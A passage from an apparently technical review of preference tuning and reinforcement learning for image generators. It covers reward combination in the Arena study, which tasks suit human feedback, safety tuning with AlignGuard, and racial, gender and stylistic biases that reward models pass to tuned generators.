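| FLUX.1-dev, objects | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, lettering | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Human evaluators also compared 100 pairs of images for each of the object and lettering tasks and favoured GRPO-Guard on image quality and overall. But Wang and colleagues left out the KL penalty in these experiments, so the results don't show that repaired clipping is a better defence than the penalty. On the object task with Stable Diffusion, GRPO-Guard still left the average 11% below the original, whereas Liu and colleagues' KL-trained model roughly held its quality scores. This comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different test prompts. Wang and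 colleagues also note that their method can't correct faults in the reward itself.

### Combining rewards in the Arena study

Ban and colleagues tried to correct the reward. Their October 2026 study is the most complete test of this approach because it used strong current generators and ended with a public vote. When they first trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell. With their own reward model, the best of five saved versions won only 50.7% of comparisons against the original, and with PickScore the best won 46.1%, so stopping training early would have gained almost nothing.

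One explanation is the use of a single score for everything. If a more attractive style raises an image's score by 0.5 and leaving out a requested object lowers it by 0.3, doing both still raises the score. When the judge rated prompt match separately, both versions fell below 50% and kept getting worse.

Their reward model is Qwen3.6-27B with one added output for the score. They trained it on about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. They also slightly varied the colour and brightness of the training images and added noise, so that the score would depend less on these surface features.

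Training the reward model on more votes produced a better generator. The team repeated the same fine-tuning with versions of the reward model saved at different points in its training. The fine-tuned generator's win rate over the original was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all the votes. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is too small to be meaningful, but the overall trend is clear.

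The team added the two checklists to this preference reward, one for requested content and one for unwanted additions. The first has about 182,000 questions for 10,000 training prompts, and the second about 26,000. To stop one reward from dominating because of its scale, they converted each into

z = (reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation

and added the results with equal weights. An intent gate switched on the second checklist only for the 3,140 prompts that a language model had classified as strict. Without the gate, training stripped out harmless detail and turned some backgrounds plain white.

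Next, they examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring faults: garbled or unrequested text, and photorealism where the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each. The text detector checks a single image, while the style detector compares the image with the original model's image for the same prompt. They applied each detector only where the fault would conflict with the prompt.

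The detectors act as a one-sided veto on the preference reward:

new preference reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here v is 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. An attractive image with garbled text might have z = 1.2, which the veto reduces to 0. A dull image with z = −0.4 keeps that value whether or not its text is garbled. If the detectors instead added 1 for a clean image and subtracted 1 for a faulty one, the dull, clean image would score 0.6 and the attractive, faulty one 0.2. The generator could then raise its score by making bland images that satisfy the detectors. The veto adds no such bonus, because an image without faults simply keeps its original z.

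Finally, the team averaged the weights of two fine-tuned models, one trained with the veto and one without. Both are LoRA corrections to the same original model, so the averaged model's correction is half of one plus half of the other. The table gives win rates over the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, with 95% intervals for the Gemini 3.5 Flash judgements where available.

| Training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
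|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's published mix of rewards | 29.0% (26.6–31.5) | 39.6% |
| Content checklist only | 36.6% (34.0–39.2) | 36.7% |
| Preference reward only | 50.7% (48.0–53.3) | 41.7% |
| Preference + content checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both checklists, no gate | 60.5% (58.0–63.0) | 55.6% |
| Both checklists, with gate | 64.2% (61.7–66.6) | 56.2% |
| As above + detectors as added reward | 52.6% (49.9–55.3) | 47.3% |
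| As above + detectors as veto | 63.5% (60.9–66.0) | 56.7% |
| Average of two versions from the veto run | 64.4% (61.8–66.8) | 54.7% |
| Average of models with and without veto | 66.0% (63.5–68.3) | 57.2% |

The first row shows that mixing rewards isn't enough, and that the choice of rewards matters at least as much as their number. This recipe combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore with stages for objects and lettering. It raised a set of automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but here it made a stronger generator much worse.

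Using the detectors as a veto gave a win rate of 0.635, compared with 0.526 when they were used as an added reward and 0.642 when they were left out. The veto therefore avoided the harm done by the added reward, but it did not raise the overall win rate. The detectors did help with text rendering. Better text rendering accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the model without detectors.

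Averaging helped because the two models failed on different prompts. One had 204 clear losses and the other had 234, but they shared only 92. With Ban and colleagues' own reward model, the gain from averaging was small enough to be due to chance. With PickScore it was larger, from 58.1% for the better of the two models to 62.6%. On 791 prompts from MMRB2, the averaged model won 60.1%. The gated second checklist added less than a point there to the simpler combination of preference and content rewards, so the checklist's advantage may depend on detailed prompts like those on Arena.

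In Arena's public vote, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1,132.8 ± 14 to 1,190 with the gated checklists and to 1,202 ± 13 after averaging. Ideogram-4's score rose from 1,204 ± 4 to 1,224 ± 13. If these margins are 95% intervals with independent errors, FLUX.2-dev gained about 69 ± 19 points and Ideogram-4 about 20 ± 14. FLUX.2-dev clearly improved, but Ideogram-4's true gain could be as small as 6 points.

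Training can also easily damage a strong model such as Ideogram-4. Its lettering got much worse, so the team added a text-recognition reward to every run. Even with that reward, the version trained on the preference reward without checklists won only 26.6% of comparisons against the original, with Gemini as the judge. The version trained with both checklists won 55.3%. The team saw no clear reward hacking in that version, so it used neither the veto nor averaging.

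Ban and colleagues trained only two base models. They also used only one random seed, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary between runs. Nobody checked the content questions by hand. The researchers work for Arena, and both the reward and the final test reflect the tastes of Arena's users.

Outside teams may be able to check part of the result, because Ban and colleagues plan to release 1,000 of their training prompts. Using these prompts and the public PickScore model, Ban and colleagues reached a win rate of 61.5%, as judged by Gemini. A replication should also measure variety, because neither the Arena votes nor the AI comparisons would show whether a generator draws the same picture every time.

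## Which image tasks suit preference feedback?

Comparisons between images work well as a training signal under four conditions:

- People can recognise a better result more easily than they can describe it. If a short rule would do, a program can apply it more cheaply and consistently.
- The generator sometimes produces a better result. Suppose it gets a request right with probability p. A rater who sees two of its images can teach it something about that request only if exactly one is right, which happens 2p(1 − p) of the time. This is half of all pairs at p = 50%, 27% at p = 16% and only 2% at p = 1%.
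- Raters broadly agree. Otherwise the generator learns an average taste that may suit nobody.
- The flaw is visible in a single image. A rater can't tell from one picture that the generator draws every doctor as a man.

Developers can sometimes work around an unmet condition. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* describes HG-DPO, which uses real photographs as the preferred images for pictures of people. The generator can then learn from a correct pose without first having to produce one.

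### General appeal and composition

Visual appeal fits these conditions best. Most people can pick the better-lit of two portraits at a glance, but few could write a rule for good lighting. Agreement between raters is only moderate, as the rater studies showed, but it is high enough for their feedback to improve a generator.

The best evidence comes from public votes. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes further training of Qwen-Image-2.0, a strong released generator. The model's Elo rating in a text-to-image arena rose from 1,115 to 1,193, equivalent to winning about 61% of votes against the original. This is close to the gain for FLUX.2-dev on Arena. The rating rose in all eight sub-categories, including photorealism (+91). The training also rewarded matching the prompt, so appeal accounts for only part of the improvement.

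Judgements of appeal can also be collected as scores for single images. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on choices between pairs and another on scores from 1 to 5. The second model assigns a probability to each score, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. For example, a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5 gives a reward of 4.2. They found that the generator trained with absolute scores made better textures and fewer artefacts, and they adopted absolute scores for all their rewards that use a vision-language model. They argue that a choice between two images doesn't show whether both are excellent or both are poor.

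This is plausible, but the evidence consists of example images. The two sets of labels also differed in more than format. Raters who compared pairs had to consider prompt match first, then distortion, then texture and beauty, while those who gave scores judged only quality and structural fidelity, so the instructions may explain part of the difference. FLUX.2-dev also made a similar gain in votes with a reward model trained on pairwise choices.

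### Counting, spatial relations and text

A prompt for four cups already specifies the correct count, so asking raters to compare two images adds little. If one image shows three cups and the other shows five, both are wrong, and the rater's choice depends on something other than the count. An object detector or text-recognition model applies the same rule every time, and Flow-GRPO made large gains in counting and text rendering using rewards from such models.

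Even for a task as simple as counting objects, a model's score depends on the scoring rule. GenEval's official rule accepts any image with at least the requested number of each object, while Zhang and Liu required the exact number. On the same images, the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 64% under the official rule and 51% under the exact-number rule.

Zhang and Liu also measured how much of Flow-GRPO's gain a user could get without training, by generating eight images and using the detector to pick one. Selection recovered 90% of the gain on five of GenEval's six skills, but only 41% on spatial relations. The original generator often left out one of the objects, and when it drew both, it arranged them as requested 39% of the time. On the 31 spatial prompts that it had failed 32 times, it placed the objects correctly in 5% of the images that contained both, compared with 98% for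 the trained version.

Learning spatial relations took a lot of feedback. In Zhang and Liu's training runs, the gain from the first 26,000 images was about the same as from one extra try per prompt. The generator began to solve spatial prompts it had never solved before only after 44,000 to 78,000 images devoted to spatial relations. Rating that many images would be a large job for people but is routine for a detector.

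A general preference reward can also damage a skill it doesn't measure, as happened with Ideogram-4's lettering. Qwen-Image-2.0's developers use a separate reward for how well an image matches its prompt, scored by a vision-language model. This reward checks objects and their number first, then attributes, positions and actions. An image that fails the most important checks gets a low score even if it looks good.

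### Editing and inpainting

A good image edit makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. Raters need to see the original as well as the finished picture, because otherwise they can't judge whether the rest has changed. Inpainting, which fills a masked region of an image, is easier to judge because the mask shows exactly what should stay the same.

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. Each model filled every masked image in 16 ways, and a reward model picked the best and worst results as a preference pair. GPT-4 then graded the trained models out of 100, given the input image, the mask and the prompt. The table shows GPT-4's grades on BrushBench, one of the two test sets.

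| Source of the preference labels | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| Random choice | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Nine reward models combined | 82.2 | 84.6 |

PickScore worked much better than HPSv2 for BrushNet and slightly worse for FLUX.1 Fill. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the scorers' opposite biases: HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, busy and vivid images, and PickScore to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones. BrushNet's output was already vivid, so HPSv2 made it garish. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images that could benefit from more colour, although its differences in the table are small enough to be mostly noise.

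The biases probably come from the reward models' training data. When GPT-4 rated the colours in 1,000 pairs each from HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, the preferred images scored 4.1 points higher than the rejected ones in HPDv2 and 0.2 points lower in Pick-a-Pic.

The team combined the nine reward models by averaging the ranks they gave each image. If HPSv2 ranks a garish image first of 16 and PickScore ranks it last, its average rank is 8.5, and an image that both rank fourth beats it. With tuned training settings, the combination raised BrushNet to 83.1 and FLUX.1 Fill to 87.6, and 30 volunteers also favoured the trained models in a blind test. But averaging only cancels biases that differ between reward models. A later version, which trained on how far apart the two images' average ranks were, gained up to another point in GPT-4's scoring but amplified the biases that the reward models shared.

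When the task was to remove an object, preference training slightly improved a measure of background preservation for both models on 600 test images. The improvement was equivalent to about 8% less squared error for BrushNet and 6% less for FLUX.1 Fill.

When an image is edited from a written instruction, no mask marks what should stay the same, so the reward has to determine this. Xu and colleagues give a vision-language model the original image, the instruction and the result, and it checks whether the edit fulfils the main request and any secondary ones. They found that such judges miss subtle changes to a person's face, so they added a model that compares the identity of the faces in the two images. The identity reward isn't enough by itself, because an editor could get a perfect score by changing nothing. With both rewards, Qwen-Image-2.0's rating in an image-editing arena rose from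 1,256 to 1,349, which corresponds to winning about 63% of votes against the original model.

Other teams use AI feedback for editing. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), Edit-R1 takes its reward from a multimodal model's output probabilities without training that model further. HP-Edit uses an evaluator designed to match human preferences. BeautyGRPO, a face-retouching method, combines a detailed aesthetic reward with sampling designed to keep the result faithful to the original.

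### Restoration and colourisation

Restoration has a correct answer, even when nobody has a record of it, and the most convincing picture may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a coat in a black-and-white photograph was equally likely to be red (−1 on some colour scale) or blue (+1). Colouring it purple (0) gives a squared error of 1 either way. Colouring it red gives a squared error of 0 or 4, which averages 2. People may well prefer the red coat because it looks more natural, even though purple has half the expected error.

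*IRPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for image restoration, argues that rewards should supplement supervised training rather than replace it. Supervised training keeps the output close to known originals, and a reward can then improve qualities that pixel error measures poorly.

*ColorFLUX* follows this order for old photographs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used supervised training to teach a FLUX model to preserve structure and choose basic colours. They then used DPO to correct the dull colours that come from faded originals. They built the preference pairs without human comparisons, using a real colour photograph as the winner and a copy with altered brightness or reduced contrast or saturation as the loser. The model's input was a greyscale version of the altered copy. Training began with strong alterations and moved on to subtle ones.

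The table shows scores out of 100 from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 50 real old photographs.

| Last training stage | Colour richness | Colour plausibility | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final adjustment | 67.8 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Supervised training on the winners | 73.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| DPO with all alterations mixed | 77.8 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| DPO from strong to subtle alterations | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.3 |

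DPO made the colours much richer but only slightly more plausible. Doubao, a commercial system in the same study, had the highest richness score (83.1) but scored only 64.9 for plausibility.

Ten image-processing researchers preferred ColorFLUX to every competing system for colouring old photographs. Neither they nor the AI judge could check whether the colours were accurate, because nobody knows the original ones. Li and colleagues explicitly aim for colours that suit modern taste. That is reasonable for a family album but risky for an archive, where people may mistake a convincing guess about the colour of a uniform or flag for evidence.

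### Medical and other specialist images

*Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) includes medical imaging among the applications of preference methods. The choice of rater matters far more here than for general appeal. A lay person shown two versions of a chest scan may prefer the smoother one, even if the smoothing has removed a small tumour. A radiologist would do better but still can't confirm that a plausible detail is real without the patient's actual measurements.

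Some errors in generated medical scans can't be seen in any single image. If 2% of scans should show a certain disease, a generator that never draws it can still produce a normal-looking scan every time. To detect the error, developers would have to count cases of the disease across many generated scans and compare the rate with real patient data.

Ma and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning recommends preference feedback for goals that are hard to state explicitly, and describes a move towards verifiable rewards in scientific fields. By that standard, medical images should be checked against measurements, and experts should compare them on qualities that the measurements miss. This conclusion is based on the nature of the task, not on a trial comparing lay and expert raters.

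### Safety tuning

Safety tuning, which trains a generator to leave out the harmful part of a request, meets most of the conditions for preference feedback. People easily recognise graphic violence or explicit sexual content, usually from a single image, and the generator can already make safe pictures. People may agree less about hateful images, whose meaning often depends on context.

The most detailed evidence comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, a method first released as SafetyDPO. They built their preference pairs automatically:

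1. They started from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, self-harm and sexual content.
2. A language model wrote a prompt for a scene containing each concept.
3. The language model then removed the concept from the prompt and changed as little else as possible.
4. The generator made an image from each prompt. The image from the edited prompt was the winner, and the other was the loser.

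The two images therefore tend to share a setting and layout and differ mainly in the harmful content. Nobody checked each pair by hand, so the method relies on the edited prompt always giving a safer image. The method produced 15,690 pairs for training and 8,000 for testing.

Each pair contributes two Diffusion-DPO losses:

loss = L(safe image preferred, given the unsafe prompt) + L(safe image preferred, given the safe prompt)

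The first term trains the generator to replace the harmful scene with a similar safe one. By itself, it would also teach the generator to ignore prompts, so the second term pairs the safe image with a prompt that describes it. Without the second term, the images matched their prompts less closely and more than twice as many were unsafe.

The team trained a separate LoRA correction for each of the seven categories, then merged them into one. For each unit in the network, they kept the version from the category whose correction most often had the strongest response across a sample of unsafe prompts. Depending on the category, 4% to 9% of images were unsafe after merging, compared with 16% to 22% for a single correction trained on all categories together.

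The table shows results before and after training. For unsafe prompts, the first three columns give the share of generated images that two automatic classifiers flagged. The team's own test prompts resemble the training data, while people wrote the prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion. FID (lower is better) and CLIPScore (higher is better) measure the effect on images generated from 3,000 ordinary captions.

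| Generator | Team's test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% | 69.8 → 71.0 | 33.5 → 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% | 70.5 → 72.0 | 35.0 → 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% | 68.9 → 75.2 | 35.6 → 34.7 |

Unsafe images fell by about two thirds or more in every test. The classifiers flagged 6% of images for ordinary captions, so some of the 7% to 17% still flagged as unsafe may be false alarms. Images matched their prompts slightly less well on all three generators. Image quality barely changed on the two older ones but worsened on SDXL, the strongest of the three, where FID rose by 9%.

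A persistent user can still get unsafe images even when the rate is low. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of producing an unsafe image, ten attempts would produce at least one 52% of the time. In practice, some prompts probably produce unsafe images often and others almost never. The tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 also resisted four methods for disguising unsafe requests as innocent text. The most effective method produced unsafe images 67% of the time on the original model and 12% on the tuned model. Users can't simply switch off the change as they can a separate filter, because it is in the weights, but anyone with the weights can train the model further.

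The choice of winning image also affects safety and image quality. AlignGuard tested two visual equivalents of a language model refusing a harmful request. With a black image as the winner, 21% of images were still unsafe and FID rose to 85.4. With a warning sign over the unsafe image as the winner, 16% were unsafe, although image quality and prompt match were slightly better than with AlignGuard's usual pairs. Those pairs, in which the winner is a matched safe image, gave by far the lowest unsafe rate.

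The effect of more data is less clear. The unsafe rate was 10% with a tenth of the training pairs, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of them. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of scale, but the uneven pattern suggests results vary considerably between runs.

These generators date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. ColorFLUX shows that the same DPO loss works on flow-matching models, but not whether the safety gains would carry over or how much they would reduce image quality. *VCE* (2025) warns that applying DPO directly to safety can destabilize the fine-tuning of autoregressive generators.

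### What developers of released models do

In 2025, two developers described the same sequence of stages. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning of Qwen-Image, the predecessor of Qwen-Image-2.0, on images that people had selected for being clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. The team then ran large-scale DPO, because it takes little compute and scales well with stored pairs, followed by a smaller amount of GRPO with a reward model.

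*Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) also puts DPO before GRPO. The GRPO stage lasted about 500 training steps and used fewer denoising steps per image to save time. A KL penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its DPO-trained version, so GRPO could refine the results of DPO but not easily undo them.

Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in their 2026 pipeline for Qwen-Image-2.0 and described no DPO stage. They trained two specialist versions of the generator. The text-to-image version was rewarded for prompt match, aesthetics and portraits, with weights that depended on the type of prompt. The editing version was rewarded for following instructions and preserving faces. They trained both only on prompts for which the original generator's images received clearly different rewards.

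Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few rounds, so the researchers used a subset, mostly early steps that determine the layout. Using guidance both to generate images and in the training objective made the images collapse. When the researchers left it out of both, rewards rose but the generator forgot artistic styles and the faces of celebrities. Using guidance only to generate the images avoided both the collapse and the forgetting.

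Finally, they combined the specialists through distillation. A fresh copy of the original generator makes an image, and at each step training moves its predicted velocity towards that of the relevant specialist:

loss = sum over steps of ‖v_combined − v_specialist‖²

This stage needs no reward model. The combined generator learns to reproduce the specialists' guided results without using guidance itself, so it needs only one prediction per step. The team reports that this worked better than training one model on all the rewards at once, which still let faces drift during complex edits. The only evidence given for this comparison is example images, and the arena gains reflect the whole pipeline rather than this stage alone.

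### Matching the signal to the task

| Task | Suitable signal | Best evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appeal and composition | Human choices or scores, with a separate check of prompt match | Public votes on Qwen-Image-2.0 (Xu and colleagues) and FLUX.2-dev | One dominant style and less variety |
| Counting and spatial relations | Object detector or checklist | Flow-GRPO's GenEval results, analysed by Zhang and Liu | Correct objects in a poor picture |
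| Rendered text | Text recognition | Flow-GRPO's lettering results | Lettering that crowds out the scene |
| Inpainting and object removal | Several reward models combined, plus a background check | GPT-4 grades and a blind test with 30 volunteers (Yuan and colleagues) | Biases that the reward models share |
| Editing from instructions | Judge that sees the original, plus a face-identity score | Public votes on Qwen-Image-2.0's edits (Xu and colleagues) | Changes that nobody requested |
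| Restoration | Error against known originals, with preference as a supplement | Argument in *IRPO* | Convincing but invented detail |
| Colourisation | Real photographs paired with faded copies | Ten researchers' choices on 50 old photographs (Li and colleagues) | Attractive but false colours |
| Medical images | Measurements and expert review | Reasoning from the task, without a direct trial | Missing or invented signs of disease |
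| Safety | Matched pairs of safe and unsafe images | Tests on three generators from 2022 and 2023 (Liu and colleagues) | Unknown protection and quality loss on newer generators |

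## Whose preferences does the model learn?

Preference tuning gives a generator one default for all its users, and a small number of people usually decide it. For the HPSv2 dataset, 57 hired staff ranked images for prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten, following a guide that put image quality ahead of matching the prompt. Other teams then used the HPSv2 score to train their own generators, so the staff's choices and the guide they followed also shape the images those generators' users get.

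It is often hard to trace where a default came from. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1, an updated version of the score. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that HPSv2.1's training data is unreleased. Filtering also affects which preferences a model learns. HPSv3's developers selected both raters and image pairs for agreement, which removes many minority tastes before training begins.

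### Who appears in the picture

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how raising an image's score affects the people shown in it. They used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise, not the weights, on three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a distilled version of PixArt-α. As a control, they ran the same search with a score that rewards fine detail and is not based on human preferences.

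In one experiment, Magid and colleagues used prompts that named the person's race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". An automatic classifier graded each image for sexual content, and they counted any image graded above neutral. Raising PickScore increased the share of such images by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The proportion of bare skin also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. They cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. Sexual content in that dataset is a plausible cause of these increases, but they did not test this.

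A second experiment used prompts that didn't specify the person's demographic group, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital". For each group, the team searched for starting noise that made the generator draw someone from that group. They then optimised the noise and classified the person in the new image. The table shows the percentage of images classified as White after optimisation.

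| Score being raised | First image Asian (147) | First image Black (461) | First image Latino (78) | First image White (1,114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 15.6 | 5.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
| Fine detail (control) | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

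HPS and ImageReward turned most people White, far more often than the control did. PickScore, which sexualised women the most, turned Black subjects White slightly less often than the control did. Reward models therefore don't share a single bias, and switching to another one may introduce a different problem.

The direction of the search also matters. When the search lowered the HPS or ImageReward score, about three quarters of the Black subjects stayed Black, compared with 12% to 15% when it raised the score. Disturbing the noise can't explain that difference by itself.

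The race classifier is a weaker part of the study. For each race, it averages CLIP's features over portraits of people who reported being that race, then gives each new image the label of the nearest average. HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so raising its score could shift an image's CLIP features in ways that people wouldn't notice. But ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP, and had nearly the same effect, while PickScore also builds on CLIP and didn't have that effect. The shared network is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. The numbers for Latino subjects are rough, since there were only 78 images and even the control changed the label of a third of them to White.

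To look for the cause, Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of images in which mainly the person's race or gender changes. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for flattering descriptions and below them for unflattering ones. For occupations, the gap between men's and women's scores tended to follow the share of women in that job in the United States. The images within a set also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background, so race and gender may not fully explain each gap.

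### Does the bias reach the weights?

Noise optimisation shows which way a score pushes an image, but not how far fine-tuning would move a generator. ReNO pushes a single image as hard as the search allows, while fine-tuning spreads the push over thousands of prompts, often with a KL penalty, and mostly learns from images the generator already makes. Many of the starting images in the race experiment were ones the generator would rarely have drawn without help. But the watercolour example showed that a small bias in the reward can have a large effect after fine-tuning.

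Cai and colleagues measured bias in video generators before and after training. They first examined human choices between two images, one showing a man and the other a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, raters favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18. The Pick-a-Pic result is weak, since a coin toss for each activity would give 11 or more about a quarter of the time.

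The reward models showed a clearer difference. The team used FLUX to generate images of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and scored the images against prompts that referred to the subject only as a "person". CLIP, the starting point for both HPSv2.0 and PickScore, scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men. After training on HPDv2, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. PickScore's gap stayed close to CLIP's.

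They then used each reward to tune the same video generator. They also built two extreme rewards from 2.94 million pairs that showed the same action and ethnicity but different genders, one with the man always winning and the other with the woman always winning. The table converts the team's gender measure into the percentage of men in videos of "a person" from each ethnic group.

| Reward used for tuning | Men's score minus women's, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
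|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

Fine-tuning raised the share of men in the videos with every reward that scored men higher and lowered it with every reward that scored women higher. This is good evidence that fine-tuning transfers a reward's bias to the generator's weights. But the size of the bias does not reliably predict the size of the effect. The reward built to favour women did so more than seven times as strongly as HPSv2.1, yet it changed the videos less. The generator also still produced more men than women with every reward.

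Adding other rewards can change the outcome. T2V-Turbo, a released model tuned on HPSv2.1 and two video scores, draws men 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the generator it came from. Tuning on HPSv2.1 alone had shifted a similar generator strongly away from men. Developers can't safely predict a tuned model's bias from one of its rewards, so they have to measure it in the finished model.

Balance on one attribute doesn't guarantee balance on another. For prompts that said only "a person", the chance that two videos would show people from different ethnic groups fell from 14% before tuning to 10% with HPSv2.1, which had done the most for gender balance. With PickScore it was 15%. Tuning also made the person's apparent gender more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, which made the output more heavily male, the share of videos in which apparent gender never changed between frames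 rose from 89% to 98%.

Automatic models supplied the labels here too. Their labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity on 400 videos, so the results for gender are more reliable. The two studies also had different results for race. On the FLUX images, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both scored White people below the average of the seven groups, while Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The two studies used very different images: staged activities in one, and several sets of faces and workplace scenes in the other. A racial ranking from one set of images may not hold on another.

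### Taking a direction out of the reward

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* proposes a repair to the reward itself. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* starts from the finding that rewards based on CLIP encode perceived race and gender in their visual features, so that both DPO and GRPO can narrow the range of people a generator draws. A simple linear classifier first finds the direction d in feature space that best separates two groups. The method then removes that direction from every image's features f before computing the reward:

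f′ = f − (f · d) d

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and two images have features (2, 1) and (1.4, 0.2). They differ only along d, and the formula turns both into (0.8, −0.6), so they receive the same reward. The formula leaves unchanged anything at right angles to d, which might include sharpness or composition.

Developers need demographic labels only once, to find the direction. In tests on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method restored most of the variety in race and gender that preference tuning had removed, while keeping image quality and prompt match. It can't correct a skew that existed before preference tuning, because it only stops the reward from adding to it. It could also weaken the reward when the user specifies a person's race or gender. If the prompt asks for a Black doctor, a reward with no information about race can't favor images that show one. Because the method is linear, it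 also doesn't remove information about race or gender that is encoded nonlinearly.

### When the user wants an ugly picture

Defaults affect style as well as people. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user deliberately asks for an image most people would call unattractive. They took 300 captions from COCO, a public set of captioned photographs, and had a language model add two to four effects that VisionReward's rating guide describes as bad, such as harsh colours, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Each generator made one image from each caption and one from its altered version.

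For the altered prompts, a large Qwen model judged which of the two images fitted better, and its judgments agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80). Among the reward models, HPSv3 chose the same image as Qwen in 38% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 57%, ImageReward in 76% and PickScore in 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which have no preference training, did so in 91% and 97%. For one prompt specifying bad lighting and noise, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to an image that matched the prompt and 11.56 to a clean one that didn't.

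The published scores imply that the unconventional image was the right answer in nearly every pair in the test, so a model that always picked the uglier image would score very high. CLIP's 91% is therefore hard to interpret, but HPSv3's 38% means it usually chose the polished image despite an explicit request for the unconventional one.

The rating rules probably explain part of this, because HPSv3 learned partly from HPDv2, whose raters had to put image quality first. A reward model that penalises requested blur is applying something close to its raters' instructions. Guo and colleagues similarly say that these models do what their developers intended and that the goal itself is the problem.

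The results for emotions followed the same pattern. The team edited a happy face to look angry, frightened or sad, then used each reward model to choose between the versions for a prompt that named the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose correctly 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2.

Their best-known example is Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which HPSv3 scores at 5.23, while polished AI images typically score 10 to 15. The gap is striking but weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry scores aren't comparable between prompts. The same problem affects the team's finding that about 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, below most modern generators.

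One test used 2,928 photographs with blur, grain or extreme exposure that was apparently deliberate. An AI model wrote a prompt describing each photograph's subject and style, and another model generated a clean image of the same subject without the style. When both were scored against the full prompt, the clean image scored an average of 5.9 points higher than the real photograph, and 13.2 points higher where the photograph imitated damaged film.

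### What the tuned generators do

The results for generators are more mixed than for reward models. The table gives the average HPSv3 score of each generator's images. Both HPSv3 columns use the plain caption for scoring, so a large fall means the generator moved far from its polished default when prompted to. The last column gives BLIP's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the image still matches the unconventional prompt.

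| Generator | Plain prompt | Unconventional prompt | BLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 0.89 |
| FLUX tuned with DanceGRPO | 13.9 | 12.8 | 0.81 |
| FLUX tuned with Pref-GRPO | 13.0 | 10.2 | 0.92 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 0.95 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 0.92 |
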